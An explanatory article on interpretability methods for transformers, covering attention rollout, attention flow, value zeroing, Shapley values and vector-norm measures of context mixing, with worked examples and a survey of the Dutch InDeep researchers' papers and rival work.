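# Attention flow, value zeroing and related methods for measuring which words a language model uses

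## What it means to ask which words a model used

When a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", at least one of the earlier words must have led it to produce a plural verb. Attribution methods try to identify which words did so by giving each input word a score for its influence on the model's output. A grammarian would say that the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, and that "cabinet" has no effect even though it is right next to the verb. The model may have relied on "keys" in the same way, or it may have reached the right answer by another route. Researchers can't tell which from the output alone, so they have to examine the computation inside the network, or change the input and see what happens.

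Researchers at three Dutch universities have built a family of such methods. In Amsterdam, Samira Abnar, Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema worked on attention and on ways of splitting a network's output into parts; in Tilburg, Hosein Mohebbi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi studied how words mix inside a layer; in Groningen, Gabriele Sarti, Arianna Bisazza and Malvina Nissim worked on generated text and translation. Much of this work belonged to InDeep, a consortium of five universities that studies how to interpret models of text, speech and music, with 2 million euro from the Dutch research council NWO. InDeep's own description says the project ends in mid-2026, but VU Amsterdam, one of the five, lists it as active until the end of August 2027. Zuidema, the project leader, is an associate professor at Amsterdam, according to Underline's profile. Bisazza is an associate professor at Groningen,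 according to the university, and Nissim is a professor there. Chrupała is one of InDeep's Tilburg investigators. Mohebbi is a final-year doctoral candidate at Tilburg, by the latest account on a personal homepage, and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) lists both Mohebbi and Alishahi at Tilburg. Abnar moved to Apple and studied the scaling of sparse models there (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Parameters vs FLOPs*). Jumelet is now a postdoc in Groningen's InCLow group. Sarti defended a doctorate at Groningen on 11 December 2025, the first in the project to do so according to InDeep's *Events* page, and joined Northeastern University in Boston as a postdoc in 2026.

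### Inside one layer

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, though in the examples below every word is one token. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and a series of layers then rewrites these vectors. The vector for "cabinet" initially holds little more than the word's identity. By the last layer, the vector at the same position has to hold the information needed to predict the next word.

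Call the vector at position $i$, as it enters a layer, $x_i$. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets the attention weight:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

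Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ is thus the share with which position $i$ reads from position $j$. What it reads is the value vector, and the head's output is a weighted sum of these:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j$$

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which introduced value zeroing, describes the steps that follow in a transformer encoder. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads and multiplies them by another learned matrix. A residual connection adds back the original $x_i$. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The result goes through a feed-forward network, which consists of two learned matrices with a simple nonlinear function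 between them (in the simplest version, it replaces negative numbers with zero). This network processes each position separately and has its own residual connection and normalization. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that modern models normalize before each block, while early ones did so afterwards.

The residual connection, normalization and feed-forward networks all make attention weights harder to interpret. The residual connection carries a position's own content past the attention heads, so the weights do not reflect it. Normalization makes each token's contribution depend on the others, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all of them. The feed-forward networks hold most of an encoder's parameters. They do not move information between positions, but they can amplify or erase what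 attention has just brought in.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Transformers come in two main types. In an encoder, every position can read from every other, and the model is typically trained to fill in hidden words. In a decoder, position $i$ can read only from positions up to and including $i$, and the model is trained to predict the next token. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls encoders masked models and decoders autoregressive models. Chatbots are decoders, whereas much of the early work on attribution used encoders. In a decoder, researchers study the vector at "cabinet", the last position before the verb, because the prediction "are" comes from it. In an encoder, they replace the verb with a mask token and study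 the vector at that position.

### Reading, mixing and influence

Asking which words a model used can mean any of three things. It can mean asking where a position attends, which attention weights show directly. It can mean asking what information enters that position's representation. Within a layer, the process of building one token's representation from other tokens' information is called context mixing. Or it can mean asking what changes the output, which is attribution in the strict sense.

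The answers can differ even in a toy case. Suppose that one head at the position of "cabinet" gives a weight of 0.6 to "The", whose value vector is (0.1, 0), and a weight of 0.2 to "keys", whose value vector is (0, 2). Then "The" adds (0.06, 0) to the head's output and "keys" adds (0, 0.4). The weight on "The" is three times as large, yet "keys" contributes more than six times as much. Even a large contribution to one vector may not affect the verb. If the contribution from "keys" encoded its topic (metal objects, doors) and not its grammatical number, later layers could use it to predict other words and still choose between "is" and "are" on some other basis.

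To compare methods, it helps to have sentences where the important word is known in advance, as in tests of subject-verb agreement. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) used a dataset of such sentences that Linzen and colleagues had published in 2016. They trained a small six-layer encoder to predict whether a sentence's verb was singular or plural from the words before it. In "the key to the cabinets", the right answer depends on "key". "Cabinets" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that can mislead the model. Sentences with attractors are useful because a model that merely copied the number of the nearest noun would get them wrong. The encoder was right 96% of the time.

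*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses a different collection, BLiMP, made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb "do" is hidden, and the cue word "pictures" determines whether it should be "do" or "does". The paper's 4,276 examples also cover agreement between determiner and noun ("these hospitals") and between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers back to. The encoder BERT chose the right form in 96% of these examples without further training. MultiBLiMP 1.0, by Jaap Jumelet and others, has more than 128,000 such pairs in 101 languages.

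High accuracy on such a test shows that information about number reaches the prediction, but it shows less about how it gets there. In both "the key to the cabinets" and "The pictures of Martha", the subject is also the first noun, so a model with the crude rule "agree with the first noun" would score as well as one that uses the grammar to find the subject.

### Measuring the effect on the output

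The simplest way to measure a word's influence is to remove it. Abnar and Zuidema define blank-out as replacing the input tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changes. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.85 after "The keys to the cabinet". If blanking "keys" lowers this to 0.20, "keys" scores 0.65. If blanking "cabinet" raises it to 0.95, "cabinet" scores −0.10, because its presence made "are" less likely.

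The unknown-word marker is the baseline here, a neutral input that represents a missing token. No baseline is perfectly neutral. A sentence containing the marker is unlike most of what the model saw in training, and as Ferrando and colleagues point out, we may learn little about the model's behaviour on real inputs from its behaviour on such unrealistic ones. Blank-out can also miss redundant words. In "Many keys", both words signal a plural. If either is enough alone, blanking one at a time changes nothing, and both score zero even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

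A gradient can be computed without removing a word from the sentence. It measures how fast the output would change if the numbers in a token's input vector changed slightly, and researchers usually reduce it to one score per token by taking the length of the gradient vector. The gradient describes the model only very close to the actual input, which is a problem when the model is confident. Suppose the probability of "are" follows the standard S-shaped curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the evidence for a plural. The slope of the curve is $p(1-p)$. With no evidence either way ($s = 0$) the slope is 0.25, but at $s = 6$, where $p$ is above 0.997, it is about 0.0025. So if "keys" has made the model almost certain, the gradient for "keys" can be a hundred times smaller than if the model were unsure. One response is to use integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from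 a baseline to the real input.

The Shapley value deals with redundancy in a more principled way. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the amount that a group $S$ can earn without the others. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

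The bracketed term is what $i$ adds by joining the group $S$, and the fraction in front is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore a player's marginal contribution averaged over all joining orders. For a language model, the players are tokens, and $v(S)$ is the probability the model assigns to "are" when the tokens in $S$ are present and a baseline replaces the rest.

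Take "keys" and "cabinet" as the only two players and leave the other words in place throughout. The two blank-out results above supply two of the four values needed, and the other two are equally invented:

| Nouns present | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "keys" only | 0.95 |
| "cabinet" only | 0.20 |
| both | 0.85 |

If "keys" is added first, it contributes 0.45; if it is added second, it contributes 0.65. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. For "cabinet" the two contributions are −0.30 and −0.10, which average to −0.20. The two Shapley values add up to 0.35, the difference between having both nouns and having neither. The blank-out scores, 0.65 and −0.10, add up to 0.55 and so overstate the total. The table also contains a feature interaction, meaning that the two tokens' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Separately they contribute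 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, but together they contribute 0.35, and the Shapley value splits the remaining 0.20 equally between them. This equal split is a convention, and the resulting scores no longer show that there was an interaction.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every subset of tokens. Two tokens have four subsets, but twenty have more than a million, so practical methods such as SHAP use approximations. A fair division of credit also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what the model would do if the input were different. Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau and others that SHAP can be unreliable for this purpose in realistic settings. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether the verb would change if the noun did.

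### Faithful and plausible explanations

Different methods can give different scores for the same sentence, so judging which is better requires a standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two standards that many earlier papers had treated as one: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust reasoning that the model never followed, which may be worse than having no explanation.

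Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They are equally wary of measuring whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, even though every explanation would be false.

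In the agreement test, the cue word comes from grammar, so highlighting it shows only that a method is plausible. To conclude that the method is also faithful, we have to assume that a model that gets the verb right does so by using the cue. That is reasonable for an accurate model on average, but it can fail for a particular sentence. Abnar and Zuidema give an example that their encoder got wrong: "here the NNS differ in that the female", where "NNS" stands in for some plural noun. The missing verb belongs to "female" and should be singular. When they swapped the plural noun for a singular one, the model's decision flipped, so it had depended on a noun that was not the subject. An explanation that highlighted "female" would therefore have been plausible but not faithful.

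Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method can be faithful without exception. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. Explanations that give one score per word also assume that each word contributes independently of the others, and the interaction between "keys" and "cabinet" in the table violates that assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but too unreliable for question answering.

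## Attention rollout and attention flow

Before 2019, researchers often presented attention weights as showing which words a model had relied on. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that practice on an older kind of model, a recurrent network that reads text word by word in both directions and then applies a single layer of attention. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

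Jain and Wallace found only weak agreement between attention weights and two other measures of a word's importance. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ was about 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leave-one-out scores (the effect of deleting one word). In a task of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, τ for gradients was close to 0.1. They also found alternative weights that left the output unchanged. For one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but when they constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, the predicted score stayed at 0.01.

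In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained component computes the weights, so overwriting them by hand for each review doesn't show that any trained model would attend in that way. The existence of such weights is also unsurprising, since a yes-or-no classifier reduces a review of about 179 words to one number, which it can reach in many ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original predictions with very different attention. They then gave the resulting weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (on the F1 measure of accuracy) with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. So the original weights did contain information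 about which words mattered. On a medical task, though, the adversarial weights worked just as well as the originals, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Weights that help another network also aren't necessarily faithful, because helping it doesn't establish what the first network did with a particular text.

Jain and Wallace found a sign of the underlying problem when they replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that processes each word separately. Agreement between attention and gradients on the film reviews then rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In the recurrent network, the vector at "waste" already contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on that position is not quite a weight on that word. Transformers have the same problem at every layer after the first. In "The keys to the cabinet", the vector at "to" may contain the information that "keys" is plural by the third layer.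 A head in the fourth layer that attends to "to" could be using that information, but you couldn't tell from its attention weights alone. Abnar and Zuidema found that the raw weights in their agreement model were almost uniform above the third layer, perhaps because the vectors there all held similar information.

### Tracing attention back to the input

Rollout and flow both trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens. Both start from a graph with one node per token per layer, whose edges represent attention and the residual connection.

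Let $W$ be the matrix of a layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, so that row $i$ holds the shares with which position $i$ reads from every position. Let the rows of $X_l$ be the vectors that enter layer $l$. If we ignore value vectors, normalization and the feed-forward network, attention adds $W X_l$ to what the residual connection carries forward:

$$X_{l+1} = X_l + W X_l = (W + I)\,X_l$$

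The identity matrix $I$ stands for each position's link to itself. Every row of $W$ adds up to 1 and so does every row of $I$, so the rows of $W + I$ add up to 2. Dividing by 2 turns them back into shares:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices over all $L$ layers:

$$R = A_L\,A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the score of input token $j$ for position $i$ in the top layer. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from $i$ down to $j$ and adds up the results. Each weight is a proportion, so a path with two weights of one half adds a quarter to the score.

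Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of an edge, like the width of a pipe. For each input token separately, an algorithm finds the largest amount that can flow between that token and the chosen position in the top layer. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and every node in between must pass on exactly what it receives.

A case with two tokens and two layers shows the difference. Suppose that in the first layer both tokens give 0.8 of their attention to token 1 and 0.2 to token 2. Adding the residual connection gives $A_1$ the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). In the second layer token 2 gives 0.6 of its attention to token 1 and 0.4 to itself, so its row in $A_2$ is (0.3, 0.7). The scores for token 2's final vector are then:

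| Input token | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 | min(0.3, 0.9) + min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.7 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45 | min(0.3, 0.1) + min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.7 |

Adding up the path capacities gives the flow here because no two paths share an edge. In deeper networks paths do share edges, so computing the flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm, which keeps the total through each edge within its capacity.

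Flow ranks the two tokens equally, while rollout ranks token 1 higher. This is partly because rollout scores must add up to 1, whereas flow calculates each token's score separately, with the full capacity of the network available each time. The flow scores here add up to 1.4. Flow also reduces the contribution of long paths less than rollout does. A path through six layers with a weight of 0.5 at each step contributes only 0.016 to rollout, but it can carry a flow of 0.5. A token's flow score is never lower than its rollout score, because the amounts that rollout sends along each edge always fit within the capacities. It also can't exceed 1, because the weights leaving the top position add up to 1. Since every score falls between these limits, flow tends to identify a group of important tokens without separating them sharply.

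The methods differ much more in the amount of computation they need. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give $O(d n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2 n^4)$ for flow. The rollout figure is correct if we want the scores for only one position, because we can take that position's row in the top matrix and multiply it by each of the other matrices in turn, using $n^2$ operations each time. But their formula multiplies complete matrices, which by the ordinary method takes $n^3$ operations per layer, or $O(d n^3)$ in total. With 24 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 24 billion multiplications instead of 24 million. The bound for flow is almost 600 trillion operations.

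Attention flow is feasible to compute for short texts, although Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) dismiss it as unfeasible in *ATMAN*, which introduces a rival method for generative models. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) timed several methods on a ten-word sentence. Flow took 2.3 seconds, rollout 0.15 and integrated gradients 2.7. They concede that flow's running time becomes significant for long inputs, even with the fastest known algorithms.

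### The agreement experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested the measures on their agreement model, which has six layers with eight heads each. The model predicts singular or plural from a special classification token, CLS, so they scored the input tokens from that token's position. They compared these scores with blank-out scores on 2,000 test sentences using Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from 1 for identical rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones.

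| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. They also agree better with input gradients, but by a smaller margin, with scores of 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout. The gradient scores support this conclusion, but the final-layer blank-out scores do not.

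In the top row of the table, raw weights in the first layer reach 0.69, almost the same as rollout over the whole network. Each position in that layer still holds little besides its own word. On this model, then, rollout and flow correct for attention weights becoming less reliable with depth, but they hardly improve on the raw first-layer weights. The same row also casts some doubt on the treatment of the residual connection. In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only in adding 0.5 to the CLS token's score for itself, which leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The fall from 0.69 with raw attention to 0.32 with rollout presumably comes from that one token moving up the ranking.

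Individual sentences also give some support. In "here the NNS differ in that the female", both measures gave a high score to the plural noun that had misled the model. In another sentence, about an article on large systems, the model answered correctly and both measures gave high scores to the subject, "article", and the attractor, "systems". Changing "article" to "articles" flipped the answer, so the high score for "article" is well founded. The score for "systems" is harder to judge without a similar test.

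The results did not carry over well to a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, using a copy trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On 100 sentences, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Gradients are an imperfect standard of comparison, so the low correlations don't prove that rollout and flow failed, but they do mean that the success on subject-verb agreement can't be taken as typical.

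### Are attention flows Shapley values?

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) set out to prove that flow scores are Shapley values, while raw attention, rollout and leave-one-out scores are not. If so, flow would have the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive. For example, a token that never changes the payoff, whichever other tokens are present, would always score zero.

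The proof treats the tokens of one layer as the players. A group's payoff is the amount of flow that passes through its members, with the maximum flow calculated only once, for the full graph. Blocking one player then removes only that player's outflow. According to the proof, the outflow of the others stays the same because players in the same layer have no edges between them. A player therefore adds the same amount to any group it joins, so its average contribution equals its outflow.

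Even if every step is right, the payoff in this game is attention flow, whereas the payoff in the earlier game with "keys" and "cabinet" was the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the equivalence holds only for total flow, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not its correctness. But total flow does not seem to reflect confidence either. When the flow starts from a single position such as CLS, the total is always exactly 1, whether the model is certain of "are" or undecided, because the weights leaving each node add up to 1.

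The proof also has a gap, because tokens with no edge between them can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the network, as Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. In their counterexample, two tokens each feed the same node through an edge of capacity 0.5, and only 0.5 can continue from that node. Either token alone can deliver 0.5, but both together can deliver no more than that. If we recalculate the flow for each group of tokens, whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.25. Calculating a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema do, gives 0.5 to both. A single maximum flow for the full graph, as in the proof, could take all 0.5 from one token and nothing from the other.

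Azarkhalili and Libbrecht show that this last problem is common in practice. They built the attention graph in two equivalent ways, once with the edges pointing up and once with them pointing down. For every sentence they tried, the algorithm returned the same total flow for both graphs but divided it differently among the tokens. Shapley values are unique for a given game, so scores that depend on an arbitrary choice of solution can't be Shapley values. To fix this, they add a penalty term to the definition so that it has only one solution.

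Metzger and colleagues offer another repair, which defines a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate maximum flows. The resulting proof is trivial, as they say, because any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for the game in which each group earns the sum of its members' numbers, so raw attention weights would qualify too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky could rule out raw weights only by assuming that attention shifts to other tokens when a player leaves, an assumption they don't make in their proof for flow. The Shapley property, in either repaired form, therefore gives no reason to think that flow describes a model more faithfully than rollout does.

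### What the attention graph leaves out

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is a convention. If attention adds a vector a tenth as long as the token's vector from the previous layer, most of the result comes from that earlier vector, yet attention still gets half the weight in $A$. Later measures take the lengths of the vectors into account.

The graph also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Without the value vectors, a token with a large attention weight gets a high score even if its value vector is close to zero, as "The" would have done in the earlier toy case. Attention weights are never negative, so the scores aren't either, and "cabinet" could not get the negative score that blank-out gave it.

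The calculation also ignores the model's output, and this omission matters most for explaining predictions. The scores are identical whether we ask why the model preferred "are" or why it gave some probability to "is". Deiseroth and colleagues blame this for rollout's tendency to highlight irrelevant tokens. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's experiments offer some evidence for this explanation. In one variant of flow, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight and kept only the positive results. They then masked the highest-scoring tokens in five text classification datasets, from 10% to 90% of each text, and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted label. A larger fall means that the method found tokens that mattered more to the model. Adding gradients increased the fall on all five datasets, most of all on IMDB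 film reviews, where it went from 0.31 to 0.50. Plain rollout did worse than raw final-layer attention on four of the five.

Rollout is still used, probably because it takes little compute and needs only the attention weights. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026), for instance, includes it among the methods for explaining a classifier's decisions about news text.

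### Depth, decoders and attention sinks

Rollout has another weakness, which gets worse as models get deeper. Multiplying matrices whose rows are shares tends to make the rows more alike. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the total absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows. It is 1 if two rows give weight to entirely different words and 0 if all rows are identical. In the worked example, the rows of $A_1$ are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), so the coefficient is 0.5. A second layer with the same matrix would change the rows to (0.85, 0.15) and (0.60, 0.40) and lower the coefficient to 0.25.

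Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with each measurement as a token. The coefficient of the average rollout matrix was 0.17 with three layers, 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty. With twenty layers, rollout gives practically the same scores for every position in the top layer. The study did not test language encoders. If they behave the same way, the scores for "cabinet" in a deep model would be practically the same as those for every other word in the sentence, and would no longer show which words had contributed to that position in particular.

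The shared row can still contain information. It was clearly less uniform in the trained models than in models with random weights, so training had shaped it. Its top six measurements also overlapped with those of a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, by 50% to 78% on average depending on depth. But over all 72 measurements, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues recommend using rollout only to describe how attention spreads through a network, not to attribute the network's predictions to its inputs.

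In a decoder, causal masking prevents positions from reading from later ones. The first position can therefore read only from itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0, …) at any depth. If all the rows become alike, they must become like this one. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that under causal masking, the context of every token converges exponentially toward the first token as layers accumulate, regardless of the text.

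Take three tokens that attend equally to everything they are allowed to see, and leave out the residual connection. After one layer, the third position draws a third of its content from each token. After two layers the shares are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because the first token also arrives by way of the other two. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives the general formula for a long prompt. With $x$ as the distance from the start of the prompt, as a fraction of its length, and $H$ as the number of layers, the density of influence is

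$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, attention rollout from the last token gives every position the same score in a one-layer model. With two layers, the score is 4.6 times the average at a point 1% of the way into the prompt and 0.69 times the average at the middle. Residual connections preserve each position's own content, so including them often produces a U shape with peaks at both ends of the prompt.

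Abnar and Zuidema foresaw the bias toward early tokens and advised normalizing the scores before applying either method to a decoder. Metzger and colleagues do this for flow by rescaling it so that every token would get the same score if all attention weights were equal. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether early tokens really have more influence, and the evidence on that conflicts. *RIFT* (2026), which compares rollout and flow with the effects of replacing tokens, cites work by Herasimchyk and colleagues in which a profile derived from rollout matched the measured influence of tokens in pretrained models. In *RIFT*'s own data, the effect of replacing a token was nearly independent of its position. If that holds generally, the bias is mostly an error in the measures.

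Rescaling for the shape of the graph also can't correct a bias in the learned weights. Many models direct a large share of their attention to a few tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the first token receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models. Encoders have sinks too. In BERT, many heads attend mainly to CLS, the separator token or punctuation. A common explanation is that softmax forces a head's weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the surplus goes to the sinks.

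A sink can absorb surplus attention harmlessly if its value vector is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep the tokens' representations from mixing too much. Rollout is misleading for such heads because it counts attention to a sink as heavy mixing with the first token, when little mixing takes place. Suppose that in every layer of a six-layer decoder, each later position gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token. Rollout assigns half the weight to the residual connection, so 60% of a later position's share stays with later tokens at each layer, and less than 5% is left after six layers. Rollout would therefore give the first token more than 95%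 of the credit, even if its value vectors were close to zero.

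## Measures that add value vectors, residual connections and normalization

Between 2020 and 2023, research groups in Japan, Iran and Spain published measures that added most of the components that rollout and flow leave out. Value zeroing, a Dutch measure, appeared in 2023 as an alternative to those already published.

### The length of what a token contributes

A learned matrix transforms each head's weighted sum of value vectors. This step is linear, so we can apply it to each value vector separately. Call the result $f(x_j)$. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), a group based at Tohoku University in Japan, measure the contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ by the length of the vector it adds:

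$$\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{i,j}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose a head at "cabinet" gives a weight of 0.8 to the separator token, whose transformed vector is (0.12, 0.16), and 0.2 to "keys", whose transformed vector is (1.8, 2.4). The vectors have lengths 0.2 and 3, and multiplying each length by its weight gives contributions of 0.16 and 0.6. "Keys" therefore contributes almost four times as much as the separator, even though its weight is only a quarter as large.

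In BERT, the more weight a head gives the separator token, the shorter that token's vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). This fits the view of such tokens as sinks for surplus attention. Rare words also have longer vectors than common ones (a correlation of 0.75), whereas attention weights hardly depend on word frequency.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model by matching each English word to the German word with the highest score. They compared these matches with human alignments, which tests only whether the scores are plausible. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

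*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that in five newer open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the value vector of the first token, which acts as a sink, is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. Short vectors can still affect a head's output. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), sink vectors point away from those of meaningful tokens and so cancel small contributions from them. When the researchers set the first token's value vector to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the outputs of heads that had been adding very little turned to point in the direction of the other tokens' values.

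Vector lengths don't show when contributions cancel each other. If a head gives 0.97 of its attention to a sink with the vector (−0.1, 0) and 0.03 to "The" with the vector (3, 0), the contributions along the first axis are −0.097 and 0.09. A measure based on length gives each about half the credit, although they sum to only −0.007.

### Do BERT's layers mix or preserve?

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the measure to the residual connection and the normalization that follows attention. The residual connection is easy to include because it only adds $x_i$ to position $i$'s own part. Normalization divides by a standard deviation that depends on every token, so they compute it once, from the complete vector, and divide every part by it. The parts then add up exactly to the output,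 apart from a constant. However, subtracting a token's part doesn't give the output the model would produce without that token, because removing the token would change the standard deviation.

With this decomposition, they could compare how much a position takes from elsewhere with how much it keeps. Let $m_i$ be the sum of the parts from other positions, and $p_i$ the part from position $i$ itself, through both the residual connection and its attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio is

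$$r_i = \frac{\lVert m_i \rVert}{\lVert m_i \rVert + \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

The average ratio in BERT was 97% when calculated from attention weights alone, and 49% with rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection. It was 19% when the calculation included the actual vectors, the residual connection and normalization. The same calculation gave 16% for RoBERTa, a similar encoder. Attention produces vectors much shorter than those it receives, and the learned scale in the normalization shrinks them further relative to the residual.

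The low ratio is puzzling if attention is what makes a transformer's representations depend on context, but Kobayashi and colleagues think BERT's training explains it. Most of the tokens in BERT's training input are unmasked and correct, so it mainly has to reproduce them. At masked positions, where prediction requires context, the ratio rises to between 19% and 30% in the middle and later layers. A low ratio would also explain why other researchers could replace many heads' learned attention patterns with uniform ones with little loss in performance.

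In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues reply that the residual dominates this ratio and already carries a mixture of information from different words. By the sixth layer, the vector at "cabinet" has passed through five attention layers, so preserving it also preserves any information it has gained from "keys".

The reply is right about the network as a whole. If a position kept 81% of its content at each of BERT's 12 layers and replaced the rest, only about 8% of the original would remain after the last layer, not counting anything that returned through other positions. This is a rough estimate, because a ratio of lengths isn't strictly a share of content. But the reply doesn't refute the finding that each attention block adds little to what it receives. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret their result as mixing "little by little", which is compatible with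 a thoroughly mixed final vector.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each position. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases. This is some independent evidence that the residual carries mixed information, as the reply says, though the original token is still the largest single contributor in most cases.

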